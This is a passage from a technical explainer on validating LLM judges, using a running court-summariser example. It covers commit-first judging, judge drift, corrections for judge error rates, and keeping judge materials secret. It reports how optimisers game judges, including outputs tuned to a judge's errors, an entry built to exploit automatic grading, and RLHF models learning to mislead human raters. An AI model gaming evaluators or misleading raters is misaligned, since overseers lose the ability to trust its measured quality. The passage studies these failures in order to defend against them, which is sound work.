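*More Convincing, Not More Correct* also tested commit-first judging on code. A Qwen3 1.7B model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge selected among them. When the same model judged, its pass rate was 59 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. Committing first widened that gap to 64 points, because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong. With the more capable 8B judge, committing first narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23.

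*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports a similar test, run in September with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of 12 rounds, and each round built on the best two so far. Half of each program's score came from its pass rate on a visible set of tests, and half from the verdict of Claude Opus 4.8, which used a standard judge template from the evaluation framework DeepEval. A hidden set of tests measured whether the programs worked.

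Two of the four tasks were too easy to reveal anything, because the programs were correct from the start. The table shows, for two runs, how many of the 96 programs on each of the other two tasks scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Read durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

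On the first task, the faulty programs merged intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge found the responsible line, described what it did, and praised it as correct. With commit-first judging, the judge's own solution happened to be right, and the judge no longer made this mistake.

On the second task, the ordinary judge passed many faulty programs, but by the final round of both runs the programs were fully correct. With commit-first judging, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed durations. One run ended at 95.8% on the hidden tests. The other stayed at 66.7%, the same score as the judge's own solution, even though the judge gave the programs an average score of 0.99. The optimiser had reproduced the judge's mistake, and the judge's scores did not reveal it.

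### Testing whether the judge can do the task

Gozel proposes a cheap test for this problem. The evaluator asks the judge to solve the tasks itself, then marks its solutions with checks the judge has never seen. Three attempts at each of the four tasks cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

A larger or more expensive model isn't always the better judge. Haiku solved the interval task every time, while Opus solved it once in three attempts. Haiku was also much harder to fool with the ordinary prompt, accepting only 4 faulty programs out of 96. Neither judge solved the duration task, where committing first made things worse.

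Gozel says the test predicted where commit-first judging would work, but this overstates its success on the interval task. A judge that solves a task only one time in three will usually commit to a wrong answer, yet commit-first judging succeeded there because Opus committed to a right one. Three attempts are also too few for a reliable estimate, since even three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 37%.

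A better version would use a larger sample, include problems the system gets wrong, and check the exact answers the judge will later use. For the summariser, the judge could answer questions about 50 rulings before it sees any summaries, and the lawyers could mark its answers.

The test is less useful for choosing an ordinary judge. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models on 21 tasks and found only a weak correlation between how well a model answered questions and how well it judged others' answers. The correlation was much stronger when the judge used its own answer as a reference.

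Teams are unlikely to get commit-first judging by default. Gozel examined 27 judge configurations that eight widely used evaluation frameworks supply as templates or examples. Three were for subjective tasks, and none of the other 24 used commit-first judging. Thirteen gave the judge a reference answer. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the system's answer already visible, much like the prompt that left the false-positive rate at 0.719. Gozel traced all nine to one template through a copied typo. Many teams edit these templates, so the census doesn't show what they run.

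Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, which is a reason for some caution, but the paper comes with its run records and the tests needed to check them. The narrow range of tasks is a bigger limitation. The self-play study used models of at most 14 billion parameters, mainly on school mathematics, and the study with stronger models had only two informative tasks.

### Choosing by task type

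Commit-first judging has no clear equivalent for subjective quality. A judge can work out who won a case before it reads a summary of the ruling, but there is no single correct summary for it to write in advance. If it wrote its own summary and rewarded similar ones, it would mostly be rewarding its own style.

Parts of a subjective task may still have definite answers. The summariser's judge could read the ruling first and record the parties, the outcome and any damages, then check each summary against that record. A different judge could assess clarity. No one appears to have tested this arrangement on optimised outputs, so the team would need to compare the judges' scores with the lawyers' own marking.

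The evidence supports the following rule:

- **A program or a secret answer key can check the output.** Use that check for the main result, and keep LLM judges for whatever it doesn't cover.
- **The answer is short and definite, but there is no key.** Use a commit-first judge from another family that answers before it sees the system's output. First test it on a labelled sample that includes problems the system gets wrong. If it can't solve them, committing first may make the evaluation worse.
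- **The output is long but contains facts that can be checked.** Use commit-first judging for those facts, have people look at a sample of the mismatches, and score the rest separately.
- **Quality is mainly a matter of taste or judgement.** Use a strong judge with no family link to the system or the training judge, and keep it out of tuning. Run it both with and without the rubric, and have people compare a sample of outputs. A panel can reduce the effect of one judge's quirks, but its agreement is not a substitute for human ratings.

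## Checking judge scores against human labels and objective tests

The team needs to know how often the judge in its final evaluation is wrong about the tuned summaries, whichever judge it picks. Developers often cite how well the judge agreed with people on earlier outputs. Even if that figure was accurate when measured, it may be out of date, because tuning changes the outputs the judge has to grade.

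*PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge comes to agree less with people, and lists causes such as changes in users' behaviour or in the mix of cases. Tuning a system against the judge is another cause.

Suppose half of a system's outputs are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It then agrees with accurate human labels on 85% of outputs. If tuning makes the wrong outputs more convincing, so that the judge accepts 60% of them, agreement falls to 65% even though the judge and the system's accuracy are unchanged.

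### Rank agreement before and after re-ranking

The best-documented fall in agreement comes from the UMBRELA re-ranking experiment mentioned at the start. In the original study, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, asked whether UMBRELA could replace the human assessors at TREC 2024. UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, graded the relevance of passages from 0 to 3. People graded the same passages for 27 of the 301 queries. The researchers then ranked 77 sets of search results by each set of grades and compared the two rankings using

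Kendall's tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Suppose people rank four systems A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them B, A, C, D. The rankings disagree on only one of the six pairs, A and B, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. The share of pairs in the opposite order is always (1 − tau) ÷ 2, which here is one in six.

The system rankings from UMBRELA and the assessors had a tau of 0.89, so they ordered about one pair of systems in 18 differently. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace people for ranking systems. Much of this agreement came from averaging over queries. On single queries, tau averaged 0.55, and with a random third of the 27 queries, the overall tau fell to 0.77.

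Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disputed the conclusion using the same data. Almost any judge can tell a very weak system from a strong one, so weak entries raise tau. Among the 20 best systems by human grades, tau was only 0.51, so UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed about which system was better in about a quarter of the pairs.

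One entry, uwc1, was a deliberate attempt to exploit automatic grading. The team behind it pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o grade them. GPT-4o then compared the top-graded passages in pairs, and the team ordered its results mainly by those comparisons. The entry ranked 5th by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by human grades. The team took its grading prompt from an earlier paper, so it did not need UMBRELA's own. There was no version of uwc1 without the GPT-4o judgments, so the result shows how far UMBRELA overrated the entry but not whether using those judgments made the entry worse.

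Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team re-ranked its results with UMBRELA's grades.

| Systems compared | Tau before re-ranking | Tau after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | Not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | Not reported | −0.40 |

The largest reported drop in agreement is across the top 60. Near the top of the table, agreement was already poor and fell by only 0.07. The −0.40 is the most striking figure but also the least reliable, because it compares only five systems. The two rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs, and two random orderings of five systems would disagree on at least seven about a quarter of the time.

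Some of the fall probably has nothing to do with inflation, because re-ranking every list by the same grades made the systems more alike. Human grades put the twelve systems that UMBRELA scored above 0.95 within 0.04 of one another, and 27 queries are too few to rank such close systems reliably. Clarke and Dietz had no error bars and acknowledge that noise could explain some of the differences they found. The gap between 0.95 and about 0.70 is better evidence of circularity, because sorting a list by a set of grades and then scoring it with those grades gives a near-perfect result almost automatically.

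The re-ranked lists were also better by human grades. The team behind uwc1 submitted a second entry, uwc2, which re-ranked the track's baseline using a language model's judgments. This raised the baseline from 9th to 4th place by human grades and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's.

Tau can also be high despite large errors if those errors affect all systems alike. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) found that language models judged many more documents relevant than people did, but did so across all systems without favouring particular approaches. An optimiser concentrates the judge's errors on one system, so a high tau among untuned systems is weak evidence of how accurately the judge will rank a tuned system added later.

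Using several judges does not remove the variation between queries. In the 2025 RAG track, Upadhyay and colleagues used several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across 22 queries, the overall rankings were again close to people's, but there was much more scatter on individual queries. The summariser's team has too few versions for tau to be informative, so it should compare the judge's average score with people's average for each version.

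### Correcting a pass rate

If a judge only passes or fails outputs, and the team knows its error rates, the earlier pass-rate formula can be turned around to give

true accuracy = (pass rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges.

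In the example above, sensitivity is 0.9, the false-positive rate is 0.2 and true accuracy is 0.5. The judge passes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 55% of outputs, and the formula correctly recovers the true accuracy of 0.5. After tuning raises the false-positive rate to 0.6, the judge passes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 75%. The corrected figure then depends on whether the team measured the error rates before or after tuning.

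| Error rates used | Calculation | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From before tuning | (0.75 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) | 0.79 |
| From after tuning | (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ (0.90 − 0.60) | 0.50 |

Correcting with the old rates gives 0.79, which is further from the true value than the raw 0.75. The formula divides the false gain of 20 points by 0.7, which inflates it to 29 points.

Lee and colleagues show that the estimator stays unbiased when the labelled outputs differ from the tested ones, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for both sets. The share of right answers can differ between the sets, but a difference in how convincing the wrong answers are biases the estimate. Tuning against a judge tends to create such a difference.

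A judge's error rates can differ greatly between systems even when neither was tuned on the judge. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but a Mistral judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at catching Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's, so correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

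Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (sensitivity minus the false-positive rate) for each system. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. In the example, tuning lowered it from 0.7 to 0.3. A clear difference in J between two systems is a reason not to correct both with the same error rates, but a shared correction can still mislead when there is no clear difference. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction turned a true lead of 0.3 points for Gemma into a deficit of 8.9 points.

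A judge's scores can't be corrected when it passes everything. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring AI agents that handled transactions reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. Its verdicts would have been the same for a batch with no defects, so only human review could have revealed the problem.

### Sampling labels from the tuned outputs

The new error rates have to come from people's labels on the tuned outputs. To estimate a false-positive rate near 0.6 to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, the team needs about

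1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² = 92 wrong outputs.

Nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong, so the number people have to label depends on the system's accuracy. To find 92 wrong ones, they have to label about 184 outputs if half are wrong and about 460 if a fifth are.

This is enough to show that the rate is no longer 0.2, but not enough to correct the accuracy precisely. The formula would give an accuracy of 0.63 if the team's estimate were 0.5 instead of 0.6, and 0.25 if it were 0.7.

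Sampling the judge's accepted and rejected outputs separately avoids this instability. The team then calculates

accuracy = pass rate × share of accepted outputs that are right + (1 − pass rate) × share of rejected outputs that are right.

Suppose a judge accepts 75% of outputs. People label 160 randomly chosen accepted outputs and find 96 right, then label 40 rejected ones and find 8 right. The estimated share of all outputs that are right is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50, with a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 points.

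The team assigns most of the labels to outputs the judge accepted because this group is larger and harder to predict. It also contains the wrong outputs that inflate the judge's scores. The team can read these 64 outputs to see what the optimiser learned.

The same labels give the false-positive rate if the team weights them by the judge's pass rate. Wrong accepted outputs make up 0.75 × 0.40 = 30% of all outputs, and wrong rejected ones make up 0.25 × 0.80 = 20%, so the false-positive rate is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. Counting without weights would give 64 ÷ (64 + 32) = 0.67, which is too high because accepted outputs are over-represented in the sample. If the judge has graded a large test set, its pass rate is known almost exactly, and the margin on the weighted figure is about 0.06, smaller than the 0.1 above from a similar number of wrong outputs.

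Leaving out the rejected outputs would save 40 labels, but the team could say only that accuracy was between 45% and 70%. The team would also miss any fall in the judge's sensitivity.

Responses on which two judges disagree are also worth labelling by hand. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same 3,000 responses from financial language models. One of the researchers labelled all 252 responses on which the judges disagreed and another 252 on which they agreed, without seeing either verdict. When the two groups were weighted by their frequency among all responses, DeepSeek matched the human labels on 91.4% of responses and Claude on 90.0%. The weighting was needed because disagreements made up half of the labelled sample but only 8.4% of all responses.

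For the summariser, disagreements between the training judge and a held-out judge would point to exploits that work only on the training judge. The team should still have people label some summaries that both judges accept, because a convincing mistake can fool both.

The unoptimised arm needs its own labels, and the optimiser must not have access to any of them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction's margin of error on the assumption that the labelled and tested samples are independent. The team therefore can't calculate the final figure using labels it already used to choose a version.

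### Newer estimators and what they assume

Several newer methods combine a few human labels with many judge verdicts. One of them, PPI++ (a form of prediction-powered inference), starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

estimate = people's pass rate on the labelled outputs + λ × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate on the labelled outputs).

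The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is, and in the running example it is about 0.4 after tuning. Suppose people label 200 random tuned outputs and pass 50% of them. The judge passes 78% of those 200 but 75% of all outputs, so the sample was probably slightly better than average. The estimate is 0.50 + 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.78) = 0.488.

PPI++ doesn't require the judge's error rates to stay the same after tuning, because it uses new labels. As the judge becomes less informative, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with the Mistral judge correctly put Gemma ahead, but the estimated lead of 14.9 points was three times the true lead. The method requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of those under test, so labels from before tuning would bias the estimate.

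Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the system's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. They choose the values that best fit all the human labels and judge verdicts, keeping the error rates within a plausible range calculated from the labels. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods. Making separate estimates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

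The method assumes that the same model produced the labelled and unlabelled outputs, and a tuned model counts as a different model. If the team used pre-tuning labels to limit its estimate of the false-positive rate to between 0.15 and 0.25, the method could never reach the true value of 0.6, however many verdicts the team collected.

Sometimes the judge adds nothing useful. Suppose the team has labels for 92 right and 92 wrong outputs, and a very large number of judge verdicts. In the running example, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives these margins for the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

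| Method | Margin before tuning | Margin after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, corrected with 184 labels | ±7 points | ±20 points |
| Average of 184 random human labels, no judge | ±7 points | ±7 points |

Once tuning has exploited the judge this thoroughly, the team would do better to ignore its verdicts and report the human average. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but it doesn't apply here because the corrected accuracy in that example is zero and the method cuts the interval off there.

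The reported interval should cover every source of error, including uncertainty about the judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. It calculated its intervals by resampling both the papers and the model's error rates 10,000 times, but still had to assume that those rates were constant across 65,704 pairs of comments. For the summariser, the team would resample the rulings, the labels and the tuning runs.

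### Comparing a judge with an objective test

A program that checks results can grade every output, so sample size is less of a problem. The self-play study used a hidden answer key for this purpose, and *SeekJudge* used a rule-based program to grade computer-using agents alongside each training judge. The program checked the state of the computer, such as whether a setting had changed. The table shows the unconfirmed rises reported earlier and the underlying changes in pass rate, in percentage points averaged over three kinds of task.

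| Training judge | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in rule-based pass rate | Unconfirmed rise | Judge minus rules, start | Judge minus rules, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

The rules confirmed about two-thirds of the rise for SeekJudge and OS-Themis, but only a sixth for CUAJudge. CUAJudge also went from too harsh to too lenient. In between, its average must have roughly matched the rules', and a team that checked it only then would have thought it well calibrated. The judge therefore needs checking on the final version, and preferably several times during tuning.

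SeekJudge's developers had calibrated its scores on about 1,000 attempts by the untrained agents, using labels from the same rule-based program used in this comparison. The program was therefore not a fully independent check on SeekJudge, and a judge without that calibration may inflate scores by more than 4.2 points.

Rules can also be wrong. On another benchmark, a judge running on OpenAI's Codex gave a different verdict from the rules on 71 of about 1,000 attempts. A person who didn't know which verdict came from which source agreed with the judge on 48 of them. Some of the unconfirmed rises in the table may therefore be real improvements that the rules missed.

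An optimiser can overfit to an objective test too. Agents trained directly on the rules had the highest success rates on the training tasks. But on held-out tasks scored by the same kind of rule, agents trained with SeekJudge had a success rate 3.3 points higher than theirs, averaged over two base models. The difference is about 2.9 times the standard error.

For the court summariser, a program could check the case numbers, dates and damages in each summary of the unused test rulings. The team should read a sample of the mismatches, since a summary can state a correct figure in a form the program doesn't expect.

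### When people are misled too

Human labels also contain errors, and optimisation can raise the error rate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured people's error rates in grading a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning. After training, 71% or 76% of the evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors when grading answers to questions, and 90% made more errors when grading programs. They did so despite putting in at least as much effort as before and using the full three minutes available for each question.

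Such mistakes make both the system and the judge look better than they are. Suppose the raters in the running example mark 15% of the wrong outputs as correct, and the judge accepts all of those outputs too. The raters' labels would put the system's accuracy at 57.5% instead of the true 50%, and the judge's false-positive rate at 0.53 instead of 0.60. Collecting more labels from the same raters would not correct either estimate.

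The lawyers who grade the summaries therefore need enough time to read the rulings, and should check specific facts before giving an overall mark. The team could measure the lawyers' error rates by planting summaries with known mistakes, modelled on the convincing mistakes that the judge accepted. If the planted mistakes were obvious, the lawyers would seem more reliable than they are on tuned outputs.

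Some summaries also need a second rater. Upadhyay and colleagues could not afford a second assessor for each query, so they could not tell how much of the disagreement between UMBRELA and people was ordinary disagreement among people. Human disagreement can be substantial. An independent expert working blind matched the final human labels on only 80.9% of a set of 278 difficult computer tasks from *SeekJudge*.

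The choice of human raters can determine whether a judge seems to work. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge's correlation with the experts was between 0.43 and 0.61, depending on which quality they were rating, but its correlation with the crowdworkers was between 0.03 and 0.07. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did.

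Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation above 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the ratings weren't random and would have passed a standard consistency check. But they depended on the news article and hardly at all on which system had written the summary. The system explained about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, and the experts had seen one another's first scores before giving their final ones. Still, ratings can't show whether tuning improved a system if the raters can't tell systems apart.

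The summariser's team can test for this before it spends its labelling budget. It could give the raters summaries from a good system and from one it has deliberately made worse, without saying which is which. If their ratings don't separate the two, the team needs different raters or clearer instructions.

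## Keeping judge materials secret and the results checkable

Once the court summariser's team has its scores, it has to decide what to publish. Others need the judge's prompt, rubric and answer key to reproduce the result, but the same files would help anyone tune next year's system to that judge.

One argument for openness is that outsiders find faults that insiders miss. Clarke and Dietz had the data behind the claim that UMBRELA could replace human assessors, so they were able to dispute it. Gozel could trace one weak instruction through nine judge templates because the templates were public. Secrecy also gives an advantage to anyone who already knows the judge, usually including the people who built it.

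The argument for secrecy is that leaked judge materials can raise scores almost to the maximum. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz and colleagues conclude that their judge was robust only while key parts of the evaluation stayed secret.

The team can resolve much of this conflict by keeping the materials secret until it has scored the system, then publishing them and writing new ones for the next evaluation. The main drawback is that the lawyers have to write a new answer key each time.

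| Control | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Blind submission platform | Developers reading the test items or editing outputs by hand | Tuning to a judge whose prompt they know or can guess |
| Hidden answer key | Outputs written to answer the key | Good guesses at the key |
| Prompts drawn at random | Text fitted to one prompt's wording | Errors the judge makes under every wording |
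| Marker string in released files | Accidental training on the files, if developers filter for the string | Copies without the string |
| Hash published before scoring | Unnoticed changes to the materials | Materials that were poor or had already leaked |
| Release after the evaluation closes | Tuning to the materials before scoring | Tuning to them afterwards |
| Limited score feedback | Overfitting to the test items | Judge errors that also occur on new items |

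### Blind submission platforms

On a blind evaluation platform, developers submit their system and the organisers run it, whereas in many evaluations developers download the test items, run the system themselves and send back its outputs. *Continuous Integration for Reproducible Shared Tasks with TIRA.io* (Fröbe, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2023) describes one such blind platform, TIRA. Participants package their software with everything it needs to run. TIRA stores a version that nobody can change, runs it in isolation on confidential data, and lets the organisers export a complete archive.

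The archive also helps with reproducibility, because a later researcher can run the stored software on new data without the organisers publishing the old test items. Organisers of a smaller evaluation can do much the same by hand. The organisers of *HalluScoring 2026* (2026), a contest to detect false statements made by language models, gave participants a notebook template and ran the completed notebooks on test sets they never released.

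TREC Auto-Judge applies this approach to judges. Each team submits an LLM judge, which scores reports that other teams' systems wrote for TREC. The organisers compare its ranking of those systems with the official one. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-Judge* that they anonymise the reports and keep the human assessments secret until the cycle ends. The judges therefore score the reports before any model provider could have trained on the human labels.

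According to TREC Auto-Judge's page, the organisers released the 2026 test data on 26 August and moved the deadline from 30 September to 14 October. They planned to score the entries against human assessments due after the TREC 2026 conference. The published results come from a pilot on 2025 data. The table gives each judge's Kendall's tau with the official ranking in three tracks. The DRAGUN track covers reports that help readers decide whether to trust a news article.

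| Judge | DRAGUN | RAG | RAGTIME (nugget coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching and length, no language model | 0.531 | 0.264 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.395 | 0.486 | 0.691 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.432 | 0.507 | 0.673 |

In the RAG track, the better language model judge ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently from the official ranking. In DRAGUN, both judges did worse than a formula that uses no language model. The high RAGTIME figures mostly show that LLM judges agree with one another, because Auto-ARGUE, running on another Llama model, produced the official RAGTIME scores.

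A related challenge, Rag4Reports, used a ranking by human annotators. *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, by Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, reports a tau of 0.636 for the organisers' own Auto-ARGUE and 0.559 for the best team entry. That entry used a small classifier to check whether the first available document cited for each passage supported the passage. It ignored further citations and did not look for missing content. Its developers warn against treating it as a measure of overall quality.

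### Hidden keys, rotating prompts and marker strings

To keep the summariser's answer key secret, the team should let only the two lawyers and the people who run the final evaluation open it, and should keep its contents out of error reports. A developer who learns that a summary failed because it omitted the damages has learned part of the key.

Drawing the judge's prompt at random reduces the gain from exploiting any one wording. Suppose a team writes five prompts for the same rubric and draws one for each ruling. A stock phrase that gains one point under only one of the prompts gains 0.2 points on average. A phrase that works under all five still gains the full point, so an optimiser trained this way will tend to find the errors that the prompts share.

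Those shared errors can be large. In the self-play study, the Qwen judge still accepted most wrong answers under a new prompt. Dietz and colleagues suggest sets of prompts, hidden nuggets and held-out models as guardrails, and recommend testing any guardrail by attacking it again. If the team rotates prompts, it should use the same prompt for every system on a given ruling. Otherwise one system could lead because it was graded with more of the lenient prompts.

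A marker string is a long random sequence placed in every released file so that developers can search for it and remove those files from their training data. If a model can complete the sequence from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a copy. Failure to complete it proves little, as when a judge fails to continue a summary. Searching for the string also misses websites that copy the questions without it.

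### Hashes and delayed release

Publishing a hash of the prompt and key before scoring lets the team prove later that it did not change either one after seeing the results. The proof has two requirements.

The file must be hard to guess. If the key records only which side won each of ten cases, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible keys, and anyone could hash them all and find the match. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing prevents this, as long as the number also stays secret until release.

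Somebody must also be able to check the file eventually. In a July 2026 study, *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases*, Cochran (2026) registered hashes of 40 reference answers but withheld the answers, partly because they contained private material. The paper says the hashes let readers verify that nobody edited the answers later, but readers can't do that with only the hashes. An auditor with access to the files could, and the summariser's team could arrange for one if it can't publish its key.

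In the same study, Cochran locked the plan but then accidentally uploaded an older draft to the public registry, which does not allow later changes. The draft specified 1,440 runs instead of the locked plan's 960. Cochran disclosed the mistake and deposited the right version separately. Downloading the registered file and comparing its hash with the locked plan's would have caught the error in time to make a new registration.

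Releasing the materials after an evaluation closes lets others build on them. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) turned the DRAGUN track's rubrics into a reusable test, with a judge prompt based on the human assessors' instructions. Scores for systems built before and after that release are not directly comparable, because developers of the later systems could have read the rubrics.

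Auto-Judge delays the release of its official rankings for this reason. In the meantime, participants can get scores from an online service. This creates a different leak, because each score reveals a little about the hidden data, and a developer who submits often enough can reconstruct some of it.

### Limiting feedback with the Ladder

The simplest remedy is to restrict how often developers can ask. *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (2026) allowed each team 25 submissions on part of its test set and three on the full set, with other teams' scores hidden in the final phase. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, instead restrict what each answer reveals. Their rule, written for scores where higher is better, is:

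show the new score only if it exceeds the best score shown so far by more than a fixed step; otherwise, show the old best again.

The rule also rounds each new score to the nearest multiple of the step. Here is an example with a step of 2 percentage points.

| Version of the summariser | Pass rate on the hidden rulings | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 60% |
| 2 | 61.4% | 60% |
| 3 | 62.9% | 62% |
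| 4 | 59.1% | 62% |
| 5 | 64.6% | 64% |

The developers never learn that version 2 did slightly better than version 1, or that version 4 did worse than version 3, so they can't accumulate small, lucky gains. With a step of 2 points, the displayed score can rise only about 50 times, however many versions they submit. That limits how much they can learn about the test items from the feedback.

For n test items and k submissions, Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable step the error in the best score shown is, with high probability, at most proportional to

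(log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3).

The error bound depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm. If every submission received its exact score, the worst-case error would grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many could produce ten times the error.

The guarantee is loose. With 1,000 rulings and 100 submissions, the paper's formula guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the error is within about 33 points, even with the best choice of step. With 10,000 submissions, the bound rises to 38. These figures allow for the worst possible attacker, though. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, the bias was small under the Ladder but grew rapidly under ordinary scoring. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from the usual one.

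*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the bound with a randomised version whose error shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ n^0.4, where n is the number of test items. Halving the guaranteed error then takes about 5.7 times as many items, instead of about eight. The protection also depends on treating all the developers as one participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

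Withholding scores need not slow development much. On all eight datasets in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), AI research agents that were told only whether each attempt had improved reached final results comparable to those of agents that saw the scores.

Rubrics create another problem because developers often want a separate score for each criterion. A version that sets no overall record may still be the best so far on clarity, or on some mixture of clarity and accuracy, and reporting each such record releases more information. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that in the worst case the test set must grow exponentially with the number of criteria, which eventually eliminates the Ladder's advantage.

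Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language model benchmarks with thousands of submissions. The attacker received feedback on individual tasks only for versions that no earlier version matched or beat on every task. The 90th-percentile gap across trials between the reused test and fresh items averaged 8.4 points with this feedback and 4.1 points when the attacker saw only new overall records. The attacker came first on the reused test but not on the fresh items in 95% of trials with the task feedback and 49% with only the overall records. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect. The summariser's team can reduce the risk by returning a single overall score from the hidden test and using other rulings for detailed feedback.

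None of this makes the judge more accurate. The "true score" in the Ladder's guarantee is the average score the judge would give on unlimited new rulings. If version 6 adds boilerplate that the judge overrates on every ruling, its pass rate might jump to 70%. The Ladder would show 70%, and the judge would pass about 70% of summaries of new rulings, even though the summaries are no better.

### When criteria are guessable or the provider keeps copies

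Secrecy also gives little protection if a model can work out the criteria from the task. For one of their judges, Tran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a five-item checklist from each report request alone, then count how many items each report met. On the pilot data, this judge's ranking had a tau of 0.669 with the official ranking by nugget coverage, close to their best result of 0.686.

An optimiser could use such a checklist as its own training judge without seeing the key. The result doesn't show that the checklist matched the key item by item, since a thorough report would do well on both, and the official ranking came mostly from Auto-ARGUE. The checklist also didn't predict citation support (tau of −0.048). For the summariser, a guessed checklist would probably cover the parties and the outcome. Rulings with unusual but important details would be harder to prepare for.

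A team that uses a commercial judge can't keep its judge materials secret from the company that runs the model, because each call sends that company the prompt, the rubric, any reference answer and the output under test. Cochran withheld the wiki study's reference answers from readers, but OpenAI's servers had to receive them because the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, graded against them.

A fixed version of the judge can't learn from calls made after its training ended, so the danger is to the next evaluation. If the provider keeps the calls and trains on them, both the summaries and the key may end up in the training data for a later judge or for the provider's next general model, which the team might use to build its next summariser.

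Before sending anything to the provider, the team should read the terms for its own account and save a dated copy. It should check how long the provider stores inputs and outputs, which exceptions extend that period, who can read the data, and whether the provider may train on it. If the calls pass through a cloud service or a logging tool, the team should check that company's terms too. It should record the answers in the exposure table, writing "unknown" where the terms are unclear.

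Running the judge on the team's own machines avoids retention by a model provider but limits the choice to models whose weights are available. In *TREC Auto-Judge*, Dietz, Farzi and colleagues plan to have TIRA provide a local model that submitted judges can call. If the team needs a closed model and can't rule out retention, it should use the key for only one evaluation.

### What to report

A reader who can't see the secret materials needs more information about everything else. The summariser's team should report:

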